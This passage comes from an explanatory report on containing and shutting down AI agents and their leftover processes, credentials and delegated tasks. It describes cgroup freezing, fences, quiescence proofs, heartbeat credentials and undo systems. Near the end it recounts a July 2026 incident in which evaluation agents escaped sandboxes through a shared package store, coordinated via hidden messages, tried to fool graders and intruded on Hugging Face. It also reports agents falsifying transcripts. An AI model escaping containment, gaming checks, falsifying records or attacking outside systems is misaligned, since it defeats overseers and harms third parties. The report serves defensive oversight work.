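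The trace needs repeating because items multiply in the meantime. Suppose the operator lists P0's descendants at 10:31:00, finds P2, and suspends it at 10:31:02. If P2 started P3 at 10:31:01, P3 is running and isn't on the list. Write $X_k$ for the list after $k$ passes. Each pass adds whatever the members have started or authorised since:

$$X_{k+1} = X_k \cup \text{trace}(X_k).$$

The operator can stop when $X_{k+1} = X_k$, provided every member that can start something is already suspended or blocked. If one is still active, a pass that finds nothing new shows only that that member hasn't started anything yet. The trace in this loop should follow only descent and authority. If it also followed reads and writes, the operator would suspend S and the 40 programs that read L.

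### Catching every descendant at once

A program that starts new processes quickly enough can stay ahead of this loop indefinitely. On Linux, an administrator can avoid this race with a control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process joins the group of the process that started it, according to the official documentation, *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015). If P0 had run in its own group, P2 would have stayed in that group after P1 exited, even though the process list no longer linked it to P0.

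The operator could then have suspended the whole group by writing "1" to a file named cgroup.freeze. Freezing can take a moment, and the kernel reports when it has finished. Writing "1" to cgroup.kill kills everything in the group, including processes that start while the kill is under way. A flag named "populated" drops to 0 once no live process remains, so the operator can easily check the result.

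The group has to exist before the agent starts, because moving a process into a group doesn't move the children it already has. If someone moves P2 out of a frozen group, P2 starts running again. An ordinary user can do this only with write access to the destination group and to the nearest group that contains both the frozen group and the destination. P0 runs with the employee's authority, so the administrator should deny the employee's account write access to the group that contains both.

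A more ordinary way to start a program outside the group is to ask an existing service to run it. In the example, the scheduler will start tonight's run of T, so that process will join the scheduler's group. V, K, B and N aren't processes on the server. P0's group would therefore include P2 and nothing else on the list. It would also exclude S, as it should.

Windows job objects work in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *Job Objects*, a process that joins a job stays in it permanently, and its children join by default. Microsoft's *TerminateJobObject function (jobapi2.h)* states that processes can't postpone or handle the termination of their job. An administrator can also set a job to kill all its processes when the last reference to it is closed. If the harness had held the only reference to such a job, stopping P0 would have killed P2 automatically, perhaps in the middle of its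 copy.

Child processes can escape a job if the administrator has allowed "breakaway", so a job that contains an agent should not allow it. They also escape if a program creates them through Win32_Process.Create, a Windows management interface, instead of the usual function. The operator therefore needs the trace even on a machine where every agent runs in a job.

### Effects that arrive after the stop

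A group stops processes on one machine, but an agent framework's own stop button usually does less. Khan, whose tests of cancelled runs came up earlier, compared what six frameworks' controls appear to promise with what happens:

| Failure | What happens | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| sibling leak | one action waits for approval, and another from the same step takes effect meanwhile | all five frameworks that can ask for approval before acting |
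| replay | an action happens twice when a paused run resumes | the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph |
| orphan | an action takes effect after the framework has reported the run as cancelled | all six, at least for some kinds of tool |
| zombie | an action takes effect after the framework has reported a timeout | both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

A sibling leak defeats the purpose of asking for approval. If the action is a payment, it has already gone through by the time someone clicks "reject". To find the cause, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 unrelated actions in later steps did, and neither did the 363 that depended on the approval.

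Khan then connected live models to LangGraph, with 300 runs for each of four models. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the framework was waiting for a person's decision:

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs | With the external gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |

The 18% average comes from three tasks that Khan chose because they were likely to make models request several actions together, so it is not an everyday rate. On tasks from an outside benchmark, the models mostly acted one step at a time. But whenever a model requested the risky combination, the action leaked. A newer model might request the combination more or less often, but the framework causes the leak.

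These runs also tested an approval pause, not a shutdown. Orphans and zombies are more relevant to a shutdown, and the evidence for them comes from scripted tests without a model. Those tests are good evidence that these failures can happen, but they don't show how often.

### Checking at the point of effect

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action has to pass through before it happens. Each request includes the identifier of its run and a key for the action. SoundGate refuses the request if someone has cancelled the run, if the same action has already gone through, or if a person has rejected the action. It holds any remaining actions that need approval and releases the rest.

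The check on cancelled runs is a fence. It sits at the point where an effect would happen and refuses requests that rest on withdrawn authority. A worker thread that outlives its run can keep computing, but the fence refuses its request. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write.

This holds only if every action passes through the gate (complete mediation). A wrapper around the harness's tools would cover P0's own calls but not P2. Khan also tested having the kernel block all network connections from a control group except those to the gate. P2 would inherit that restriction from P0. A tool that a programmer forgot to wrap would then fail visibly instead of bypassing the gate unnoticed. File writes and messages between local programs need further restrictions. The drawback is that all outside actions stop whenever the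 gate is down.

Revoking a credential is no substitute for a fence, because the revocation may not reach the systems that accept the credential. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* describes a test with eight gateways, each of which stored a copy of an agent's permission. Two receivers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's link to its gateways, and it still acknowledged and stored the revocation. By design, 112 of the 225 later calls went to the cut-off gateways. All 112 took effect, and the other 113 did not.

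A second test used a live agent that chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 later calls. When the revocation stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed something. The operator should count K as revoked only once the services that accept K have started refusing it, even if the cloud provider has already confirmed the revocation.

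### Showing that nothing can still act

An operator with fences at several companies wants to know when the shutdown is complete. Zhu and Wang's test is quiescence, which means that nothing can still use the withdrawn authority to produce a new effect. B can meet this test while it goes on working for its second client, as it should. Zhu and Wang trace the authority to its root, which in the example is the company's grant to P0. A carrier is anything that lets the authority outlive the agent, such as K, T, a queued message or the task at B.

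The company's ledger gives each grant a version number. The protocol begins with a cut, which retires P0's version, say version 7. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under version 7, but existing carriers keep working.

Each service where P0's authority could have an effect then puts up a fence against version 7. The services do this at different times, so the cloud provider might accept a request signed with K after the cut but before its own fence. If it does, it has to issue a receipt showing that the request came before the fence in its own log, so nobody has to compare clocks between companies.

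Fences still leave messages in transit. Suppose B's server checks its outgoing queue just before sending H a job, and H's server checks its incoming queue just before the job arrives. Both report truthfully that they have nothing, yet the job is live. Each handover therefore has a unique identifier, and the two sets have to match:

$$\{\text{handovers sent before the cut}\} = \{\text{handovers accounted for}\}.$$

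A handover is accounted for if a covered service accepted it, a fence refused it, or its enforced deadline has passed. An accepted job becomes a carrier that its new holder has to settle. Matching identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

Work that B shares between clients needs a record of which combinations of authority would be enough for it. Two possible records are

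$$\Sigma_1 = \{\{\text{company}\},\ \{\text{client}\}\}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \{\{\text{company},\ \text{client}\}\}.$$

Under $\Sigma_1$, either party's permission is enough, so the job can continue for the second client. The job has to end under $\Sigma_2$ because it needs permission from both. VERA's rule for withdrawing a delegation handles only the $\Sigma_1$ case.

Even under $\Sigma_1$, the job doesn't continue automatically. It has to move to the client's permission in a single step, after a new authorisation decision, and with exactly the same remaining work. This helps with tonight's deletion in the two clients' shared storage area. P0 requested the deletion, but the second client's permission would also allow it. If B was relying on the company's permission, the deletion stops until someone or something approves it again, though a policy that approves whatever the client allows would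 let it through. If B relied on the client's permission from the beginning, the cut doesn't affect the deletion.

A separate program then checks the evidence and gives one of three verdicts:

- quiescent, if the evidence is complete and every carrier is settled;
- not quiescent, if it finds something that can still act;
- indeterminate, if evidence is missing or contradictory.

A timeout never counts as success. If B's company offers neither a complete list of its pending work nor a fence, the verdict stays indeterminate.

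All 17 of Zhu and Wang's test cases gave the expected result. In the two cases where the operator only cancelled the work, a late effect still went through. It also went through in the one case with a cut but no fence. With both, the fence blocked it, even after a restart. An independently written checker agreed on all 17 traces. It also rejected all 44 traces that the researchers had falsified, even though they had recomputed the hashes to make each one look intact.

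These tests ran on one machine, with records standing in for real effects and no outside services. They support the logic of the protocol but can't show that a cloud provider would follow it. The safety proof also depends on nine assumptions, including that nobody can issue authority without going through the ledger, that every service has a working fence, and that the list of services is complete. That last assumption brings back the problem tracing was supposed to solve, because a service missing from the trace will be missing from the list too.

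Quiescence also covers only authority, so it misses S and C, which act on their own permissions. The verdict could therefore be "quiescent" the evening before C deletes the database.

### Deciding item by item

With everything urgent suspended or behind a fence, the operator has time to choose among eight decisions:

| Decision | What it does |
|---|---|
| kill | ends a process for good |
| suspend | stops a process but keeps its memory |
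| revoke | cancels a credential or permission |
| disable | keeps a scheduled task or trigger but prevents it from starting |
| quarantine | keeps an item but stops other programs from using it |
| restore | puts back an earlier version |
| hand over | makes a person or another system responsible for the item |
| leave | changes nothing |

How an item is connected to the agent suggests what to do first. If the agent or its descendants created the item, the operator can usually suspend, disable or quarantine it with little harm to others. If the item is a program linked to the agent by a permission, the operator should withdraw the permission and leave the program running. If the agent's data reached the program, the operator probably needs to repair the data rather than stop the program.

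Then the operator has to weigh the harm of stopping. Let $p$ be the chance that an item does damage before anyone can examine it, $h_{\text{run}}$ the cost of that damage, and $h_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of stopping the item meanwhile. Stopping it is worthwhile if

$$p \cdot h_{\text{run}} > h_{\text{stop}}.$$

Suppose P2 has a 5% chance of damaging the database within the hour, and repairs would take 40 hours of work. Leaving P2 alone then means an average loss of 2 hours, while suspending it might lose 10 minutes. Killing it could lose far more if its half-finished copy is the only good one. The numbers are guesses, but comparisons like this are why suspension is often the best choice while the operator knows little. An item that can't act on its own has a low $p$, unless something else is about to use it.

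| Item | Link to P0 | Can it still act? | What stopping could damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | descent | no | nothing | leave; keep its records |
| P2 | descent, authority | yes | a half-finished copy of the reports | suspend; kill if the original is intact, otherwise hand over to the database team to finish |
| F | data | only through S | later edits by other people | restore the old limit |
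| S | data | yes | the company's backups | leave; make it reread F |
| L | data | no | 40 programs that need it | leave |
| 28 readers of L that stopped before the "18", including U | none of P0's bytes, but perhaps a missing warning | yes | unrelated work | leave; tell U's owner about the warning |
| the other 12 readers | data | yes | unrelated work | leave; inspect what they did with the "18" |
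| T | descent | tonight | a nightly update that the company may want | disable, then delete |
| V | descent | yes | perhaps the only complete database | quarantine, then hand over to the database team |
| K | descent, authority | whenever someone uses it | a colleague's report | revoke; give the colleague another key |
| B's and H's work on the reports | authority | yes | none of the second client's work, if the permissions are separate | revoke |
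| B's deletion tonight | request from P0 | tonight | files that either client needs | suspend; ask both clients |
| N | data | when C reads it | the only record of where P0 put the data | quarantine |
| C | none yet | yes | unrelated work | leave, but keep N away from it |

Some of these decisions depend on timing. Restoring F could cause S to delete backups, because S may have added some since P0 raised the limit from 12 to 30. If the archive now holds 14, S might delete two to meet the old limit, so somebody should count the backups before restoring F.

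Disabling T keeps it from running tonight, but the company's configuration tool may detect the disabled entry and not add its own, which would leave the company without an update. The operator should therefore delete T afterwards so that the tool can add its version.

The quarantine of N also has to cover any copy in a session transcript. If C had already read N, the operator would also have to suspend C and check whatever it had started since then. Lu makes the same point about any agent or program that has already acted on saved instructions.

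Finally, somebody who didn't carry out the shutdown should check it, using records that the agents couldn't change. Lu's independent verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. In the example, the checker could confirm that P0's control group is empty, that the cloud provider refuses K, and that nothing starts tonight at T's usual time. Before anyone starts another agent in the same environment, Lu would also have them review any saved state it will reuse.

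### Undoing is a separate job

Even a perfect shutdown does not restore F or remove the reports from V. The operator should reverse those effects as a separate step after the shutdown, because an active agent can change things again during the repairs.

Goel, Po and colleagues built a system for this that works on files. Goel, Po and colleagues (2005), in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, describe three stages:

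1. Taser logs every operation on files, processes and network connections.
2. After an intrusion, it traces forward from the source and marks everything that the intrusion reached.
3. It takes the marked files from an earlier snapshot and replays only the legitimate changes.

Restoring the whole snapshot would also remove the intruder's changes, but everyone else's work since then would go too. Taser leaves unmarked files alone.

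The forward trace causes the same trouble here as in a shutdown. S read F at 10:12, so under Taser's cautious rules S's later entries in L count as illegitimate, and so does anything the 40 readers wrote after reading them. An administrator can choose looser rules, such as ignoring reads of certain log files, but the trace may then miss real damage and can produce conflicts. If an employee saved a good file in a folder that P0 created, Taser can't simply remove the folder. Taser settles conflicts over names and permissions automatically. Goel and colleagues report that it recovered correctly from a wide range of intrusions and administrators' mistakes.

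Unlike Taser, Retro (2010), which Kim, Wang and colleagues present in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, tries to work out what legitimate programs would have done without the intrusion. It reverses the unwanted action and then reruns the legitimate actions that it influenced. In the example, Retro would set the limit back to 12 and rerun S's pass from 10:12. S would now write "archive full" to L, and U would stop uploading when rerun. This is close to running a counterfactual test on the live system.

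In tests on ten attacks, Retro often repaired the machine without asking the user anything, and it avoided errors that earlier systems had made. But it slowed programs by 35% to 127%, far more than AgentLoupe's labels do, and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day. Retro also suits ordinary programs better than agents, because an agent's decisions may change on a rerun.

Recent systems for agents mostly avoid rerunning anything. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that freezes an agent's sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in) and takes a snapshot. For each supported call to an outside service, it records a compensating action, such as deleting a machine that the agent created. To go back, it runs these actions in reverse order and then restores the snapshot.

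The order in which the operator undoes the agent's steps matters. Suppose an agent rents V, copies the database to it, and then deletes the original. If the operator undid the first step first, they would delete V and the only remaining copy of the database. Working backward from the last step, the operator copies the database back and can then delete V safely. The clean-up also needs its own credentials, because the shutdown has just revoked the agent's.

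*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a similar system based on a log of tool calls. If the system can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That default is dangerous after a shutdown because tools that send email, for example, have no undo function. It would be safer to list every call to a tool without a compensating action for a person to check. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) at least acknowledges that compensating actions may not exist, by calling for them "if available".

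A compensating action can also fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the request to delete V times out, the operator doesn't know whether V is gone. Sending a request again is safe only if the first one definitely had no effect, repeating it changes nothing, or the service can detect duplicates. For example, it is safe to repeat a request to delete one named machine, but repeating a refund request could refund the payment twice.

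Some effects can't be undone. B may already have read the reports, and revoking its permission doesn't remove what it learned. The company can ask B's owner to delete its copies but may have no way to check. Nobody can unsend C's email to the employee, although someone can send a correction. If C deletes the only complete database and there is no backup, nobody can restore it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says that developers of agents that update themselves should identify irreversible actions before they turn an agent on, and control those actions more strictly. That advice applies here too. For the company, it might have meant requiring a person's approval before any agent deleted a database or sent reports to another company.

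## Where tracing breaks down and how to estimate what was missed

An operator can carry out every step of a shutdown correctly and still leave something running, because the steps cover only what the trace found. A trace can miss things for five reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | How it could happen in the example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| nothing recorded the event | the recorder was restarting when P1 started P2 | an independent record of the same events |
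| someone lost or falsified the record | the company deleted its logs before anyone used K | copies that the agent and its operator can't change |
| the link leaves nothing readable | N persuaded C to delete a folder, in words that C never repeated | rerunning C without N |
| the service is out of reach | B's company won't list its pending work | a fence, or a contract that requires a list |
| the effect passes through people or markets | an employee cancels the old server's contract because P0 reported that the move was finished | asking the employee |

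### Gaps in the records

*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) describes three levels at which a log can be incomplete: the log as a whole, the record of a single run, and the description of a single event. The last is the easiest to overlook. If the entry for P2's start lacks the parent's identifier, the log contains both processes but doesn't show that one started the other.

Consistency checks won't reveal most of these gaps. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out that the rules for valid W3C PROV records cover properties such as order and type, but don't list which records should exist. To identify missing records, the operator needs a separate source, such as the cloud provider's current inventory of keys.

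METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July 2026 incident, reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators' data was also missing a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity.

### Hidden channels

Computer scientists have worried about links that leave no readable trace for half a century. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone could run an untrusted program on private data and be sure that it passed the data to nobody else. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

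- storage that another program can read, either at once or later;
- legitimate outputs, such as the bill for using the program;
- covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the system's load.

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program would prevent leaks, but he considered this quite impractical. Controlling the covert channels might also take a lot of resources, so for people who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much information the channels could carry.

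In his 1975 reply, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Covert channels are hard to close partly because, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains, they are typically side effects of trusted software working properly, so there may be no bug to fix.

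Lampson was concerned with deliberate leaks, but most hidden links in a shutdown will be accidental, like the job that finished three minutes late because P0 kept the disk busy. Limiting a channel to one bit an hour would keep a database from leaking through it, but would help an operator less, because a single bit can decide whether a job runs. Most accidental effects of this kind are trivial, so it seems reasonable to leave them out of the trace unless the operator has reason to think the agent was hiding something, in which case a clean trace is much weaker evidence.

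### Effects that pass through people and markets

When an employee acts on something P0 wrote, the link between the message and the action is in the employee's memory. The records may show that P0 sent a message and that the employee later cancelled a contract, but not that one led to the other. Tracing is harder still in markets. If an agent's orders move a price and other traders respond, the exchange may have a record of every order but not the reasons for them. Testing whether the agent caused the other trades would mean rerunning the market without it.

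Frimpong describes two older systems, neither of them an agent, that show how much the evidence of a system's effects can vary. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, and reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. In the other case, Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". No public record shows whether three years of the tool's scores affected how recruiters judged applicants afterwards.

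It took an official inquiry to establish the Dutch effects, and no system log could have replaced it. An operator at 10:20 urgently needs to know only whether anyone has acted on P0's advice and started something that is still running, and can ask the people who received P0's messages. The operator doesn't need to trace P0's wider effects on society, and compensation and corrections can wait until after the shutdown.

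### Why "unknown" can be the right answer

Suppose B's company won't provide an inventory of its pending work and won't install a fence. The operator has asked B to cancel the task, B has replied "cancelled", and nothing has happened for an hour. Zhu and Wang, whose quiescence protocol allows a verdict of "indeterminate", prove that no cleverer reading of this evidence could do better. The argument goes as follows:

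1. Imagine two worlds that both fit everything the operator can observe. In $w_0$, B has nothing left to do for P0. In $w_1$, B's server holds one delayed callback (a request set to go out later) that still has P0's authority and can change something when it fires.
2. Without an inventory, nothing the operator can see distinguishes the two worlds. Without a fence, nothing prevents the callback from taking effect.
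3. A verifier is any procedure that turns observations into a verdict, possibly with some randomness. Since it receives the same observations in both worlds, it must declare "quiescent" with the same probability $q$ in both:

$$\Pr(\text{"quiescent"} \mid w_0) = \Pr(\text{"quiescent"} \mid w_1) = q.$$

4. A sound verifier never declares "quiescent" while something can still act. Because of $w_1$, soundness requires $q = 0$.
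5. A complete verifier always declares "quiescent" when nothing can act. Because of $w_0$, completeness requires $q = 1$.
6. No value of $q$ satisfies both, so no verifier can be both sound and complete. The sound verdict is "unknown".

Like noninterference, the argument compares possible runs, so better analysis of the run that happened can't overcome it. Another hour of silence doesn't help either, because the callback in $w_1$ could be set for next week. A signed statement from B's company that the task is cancelled shows who made the statement but not whether it is true.

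Changing the service does help. A complete inventory would let the operator tell the two worlds apart. A fence would make the difference harmless, because the callback would be refused when it fired. An enforced deadline would also work if the operator can trust the clock and the deadline covers everything derived from P0's authority. If B's callback could affect only the company's own server, the company could put the fence there and ignore what B has in its queue.

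The proof rules out certainty, but the operator can still estimate the risk of a late callback. If B's company has handled 200 earlier cancellations and two were followed by late callbacks, about 1% is a sensible starting estimate. The operator may reasonably accept that risk, as long as the shutdown report still lists "unknown" with the estimate beside it.

### Checking a random sample

The operator can estimate how much a trace misses by starting from effects instead of the agent. Suppose 20,000 files changed on the company's server this morning. The operator picks 100 of the changes at random and finds out what made each one. Some trace back to P0 and others to employees or ordinary software.

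If a share $p$ of all the changes were untraceable, the probability of drawing none of them in 100 tries would be $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% confidence bound:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

So the untraced share is probably no more than about 3%. For $n$ checks without a failure, the upper bound is about $3/n$. One failure in the 100 checks would raise it to about 4.7%.

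With 20,000 changes, a 3% bound still allows for up to 600 failures. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or 20 changes, the operator would have to check about 3,000 changes without finding a failure. The sample also has to come from the server's files, because a sample drawn from the trace would contain only changes that the trace had already connected. The bound applies only to the population sampled, so it doesn't cover changes on V, which had no chance of being selected.

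### Comparing two logs

Another method comes from counting wild animals. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, catch a second batch, and count how many are already marked. The operator can treat two logs as the two catches.

Suppose the harness's tool log finds 80 machines, keys and other cloud items that P0 created, and the cloud provider's log finds 60. Both logs contain 48 of the same items. The provider's log therefore found 48 of the 80 items in the tool log, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the items, its own 60 items imply a total of 100:

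$$\hat n = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}} = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100.$$

Together, the logs contain $80 + 60 - 48 = 92$ different items, so an estimated 8 are in neither.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies more advanced versions of this method to deaths in Gaza, lists the assumptions behind the simple one:

- The population doesn't change between the two counts. The operator should therefore suspend anything that can create new items before counting.
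- Every item is equally likely to appear in a given log.
- Appearing in one log doesn't make an item more or less likely to appear in the other.
- Nobody makes mistakes in matching. If the two logs use different names for six of the shared items and the operator fails to match them, the overlap falls to 42 and the estimate rises to 114.

Computer logs are unlikely to meet the middle two. Suppose there really are 100 items, of which 50 are easy to record and 50 are hard. Each log independently finds an easy item 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. On average, each log then has $45 + 15 = 60$ items, and $40.5 + 4.5 = 45$ are in both. The estimate is

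$$\hat n = \frac{60 \times 60}{45} = 80.$$

Together the two logs contain 75 distinct items, so the operator concludes that 5 are missing when 25 are. The logs overlap heavily because both record the same easily detected items, and this makes them look more thorough than they are.

Census statisticians call this correlation bias. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that it can arise even when neither list influences the other, if some items are harder to catch in both. Being on one list can also make an item more likely to appear on the other. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) gives the example of people who test positive for hepatitis A and are then more likely to visit a hospital. They appear in both sets of records, which makes the estimated number of cases too low.

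In a shutdown, the worst case is an item that neither log can record. If P0's scripts created another 50 items through a service that neither log covers, the first calculation would still give 100, though the true total would be 150. The estimate of 8 unseen items is therefore probably a minimum.

The bias disappears if only one of two independent lists is uneven. If the second log in the example found every item with the same 60% probability, the overlap would average 36 and the estimate would be the correct 100. So a less thorough check that is equally likely to find any item can be more useful than a second thorough log that tends to miss the same items as the first. A third list lets statisticians model some of the dependence between lists, but adding lists can't reveal items that none of them can detect. Lu similarly points out that supervisors who review an agent's actions may rely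 on the same wrong information or overlook the same risks, so their agreement doesn't establish that the actions are safe.

### Planted items and drills

The operator can measure misses more directly by planting things to find. Before any emergency, a colleague has a test agent create 50 harmless items and keeps the list secret. The operator then traces the agent from the ordinary logs:

| Type of item | Planted | Found |
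|---|---|---|
| processes | 20 | 20 |
| scheduled tasks | 10 | 10 |
| keys | 10 | 9 |
| tasks given to other agents | 10 | 6 |
| all | 50 | 45 |

The separate rates matter more than the overall 90%. If a real trace later finds 12 delegated tasks, the 60% rate suggests there were about 20 in total, while the overall rate would suggest only 13. The 60% is rough because it is based on ten planted tasks, but it does show where the company's records are weakest.

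*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* describes a similar test by Chan and colleagues, who compared the graphs that provenance recorders produced with a control graph of known activity. The choice of known activity limits such a test. People tend to plant the kinds of item they already thought to record, which brings back the shared blind spot. One way to reduce this problem is to let an agent do realistic work in a test environment that records everything, then give the operator only the logs the company would normally have. The agent will probably leave behind things that nobody would have thought to plant.

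A shutdown drill tests the whole procedure. An agent works for an hour on a copy of the company's systems, somebody stops it without warning, and the operator has to find and deal with everything it set in motion. Someone else then checks what the operator missed and whether the operator interrupted any unrelated work. The testers can move the copy's clock forward to see whether a scheduled job starts again next month.

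Drills are expensive, so a company may run only a few. Twenty drills without a miss would still be consistent with missing something in up to 14% of shutdowns. But even one drill can reveal practical problems, such as an operator who lacks permission to disable a key.

### Permissions that expire unless renewed

All of this effort goes into finding things. A company could instead design its systems so that less needs finding.

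Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes permissions that lapse when the agent that granted them stops. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

1. Every 10 seconds, the parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, that identifies the current time period.
2. Each program or subagent with a credential derived from the parent attaches a recent heartbeat to its requests.
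3. The service that receives a request checks the signatures against a public key it already has. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old by its own clock.
4. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and soon no service accepts the derived credentials.

The time during which a leftover credential still works is at most

$$W_z \leq W_{\max} + \Delta_h + \epsilon,$$

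where $W_{\max}$ is the maximum age of a heartbeat, $\Delta_h$ the interval between heartbeats and $\epsilon$ the difference between clocks. With accurate clocks this comes to 40 seconds, compared with up to 3,600 for an ordinary token that lasts an hour.

In one test, five workers running on GPT-4o mini kept making tool calls after Deochake killed the agent in charge of them. With ordinary tokens, they made 175 more calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats and a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another test, killing the agent at the top of a four-level hierarchy cut off all 48 agents below it within the same limit.

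The advantage is that nobody needs a list. If K had depended on P0's heartbeat, the cloud provider would have refused it by 10:20:40, even if the operator didn't know K existed, and no matter how many programs had copies.

But the calls made before the cutoff still count, and one of those 48 could have deleted a database. Heartbeats also don't help anyone notice sooner that an agent needs stopping. Their other main drawback is that a healthy group of agents freezes if a network fault blocks heartbeats for 40 seconds, which Deochake acknowledges would be unacceptable for critical work. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats got lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Signing heartbeats in advance reduces such errors but can let credentials outlive the agent for longer. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow extends the limit to 70 seconds. Anyone who steals the parent's signing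 key can produce fresh heartbeats until someone tells every service to reject that key. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts that the scheme cuts off a whole hierarchy if its assumptions about clocks and keys hold.

Surapani and colleagues point out that expiry isn't tied to the task, so a token can remain valid after its task is finished or run out in the middle of one. People who have to renew permissions too often also get tired of it and grant broad approvals in advance, which defeats the purpose of expiry. Heartbeats avoid most of that by renewing automatically, but they also keep renewing permission for a finished task until somebody stops the parent.

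### Sealed environments and broad halts

In a sealed environment, the agent works on a copy of the data, on a machine it can't reach out of. The operator can afterwards delete the whole machine, including its processes, scheduled jobs and notes, without tracing how they are connected. Containing the agent's effects matters because, as Lu notes, a shutdown can't necessarily undo an effect that has already reached another organisation.

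The drawback of isolation is that useful agents need exits. P0's job was to move a database to another server, so its environment would have needed at least one exit. Each exit needs its own records and checks, and a mistake in any of them can undo the isolation. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that the agents got out through a shared service it had provided for installing software.

A broad halt is cruder still. The operator stops every agent and revokes every credential that might be involved, without working out which ones belong to P0. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much the trace may have missed. Suppose the operator expects 8 unseen items, each with a 5% chance of causing 40 hours of repairs. The expected loss is

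$$8 \times 0.05 \times 40 = 16 \text{ hours}.$$

Pausing 30 unrelated agents for 20 minutes each loses 10 hours of agent time, so the broad halt is the better choice if it would stop those items. Pausing 300 agents would lose 100 hours, so the operator should probably keep tracing.

A halt gives investigators time, but they still have to find out what went wrong. On 5 July, after an earlier compromise, OpenAI took the shared service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restricted the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, using a different vulnerability. Better tracing might not have prevented this, but restarting agents without knowing what they were doing is risky.

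| Response | Main cost | Best argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| better tracing | recording, storage and investigators' time, with some misses | unrelated work continues, and the operator learns what to repair |
| expiring permissions | healthy agents freeze when renewal fails | they cut off credentials that nobody has found |
| sealed environments | the agent can do less, and every exit needs checking | the operator can delete everything inside at once |
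| broad halts | they interrupt everyone | they are fast and work even when the records are poor |

The case for better tracing is strongest when a company can't redesign the systems its agents use, or when it needs to undo what an agent did, since expired permissions don't restore a settings file. When a miss would be serious, the other designs have the stronger case because they protect the company even if the operator hasn't thought of everything. OpenAI chose some of each after the incident. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it plans more isolated environments and tighter internet access, along with more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

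Using both seems right for an ordinary company too, with expiry as the default for credentials and tracing for anything that doesn't need a credential. If P0 had run in its own control group with heartbeat-bound credentials, the operator could have stopped P2 with one command, and K and B's access to the reports would have lapsed within a minute. The operator would still have had to trace F, N and V, as well as T, which would have stayed on the schedule and failed every night because its key had expired.

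## A real case: the OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to trace and shut down far more than a single P0. It was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the agents all installed software from the same package store, and they began leaving messages for each other there. They also found a way through the store to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

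The agents were trying to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for help, then for ways to fool the software they believed would mark their work. No person had told them to attack anyone, so there was no plan or order from which to start tracing. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a pair of outside research groups each reconstructed what happened from different records.

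### What Hugging Face could trace

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it then had AI agents read the intruder's action log. It first tried models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

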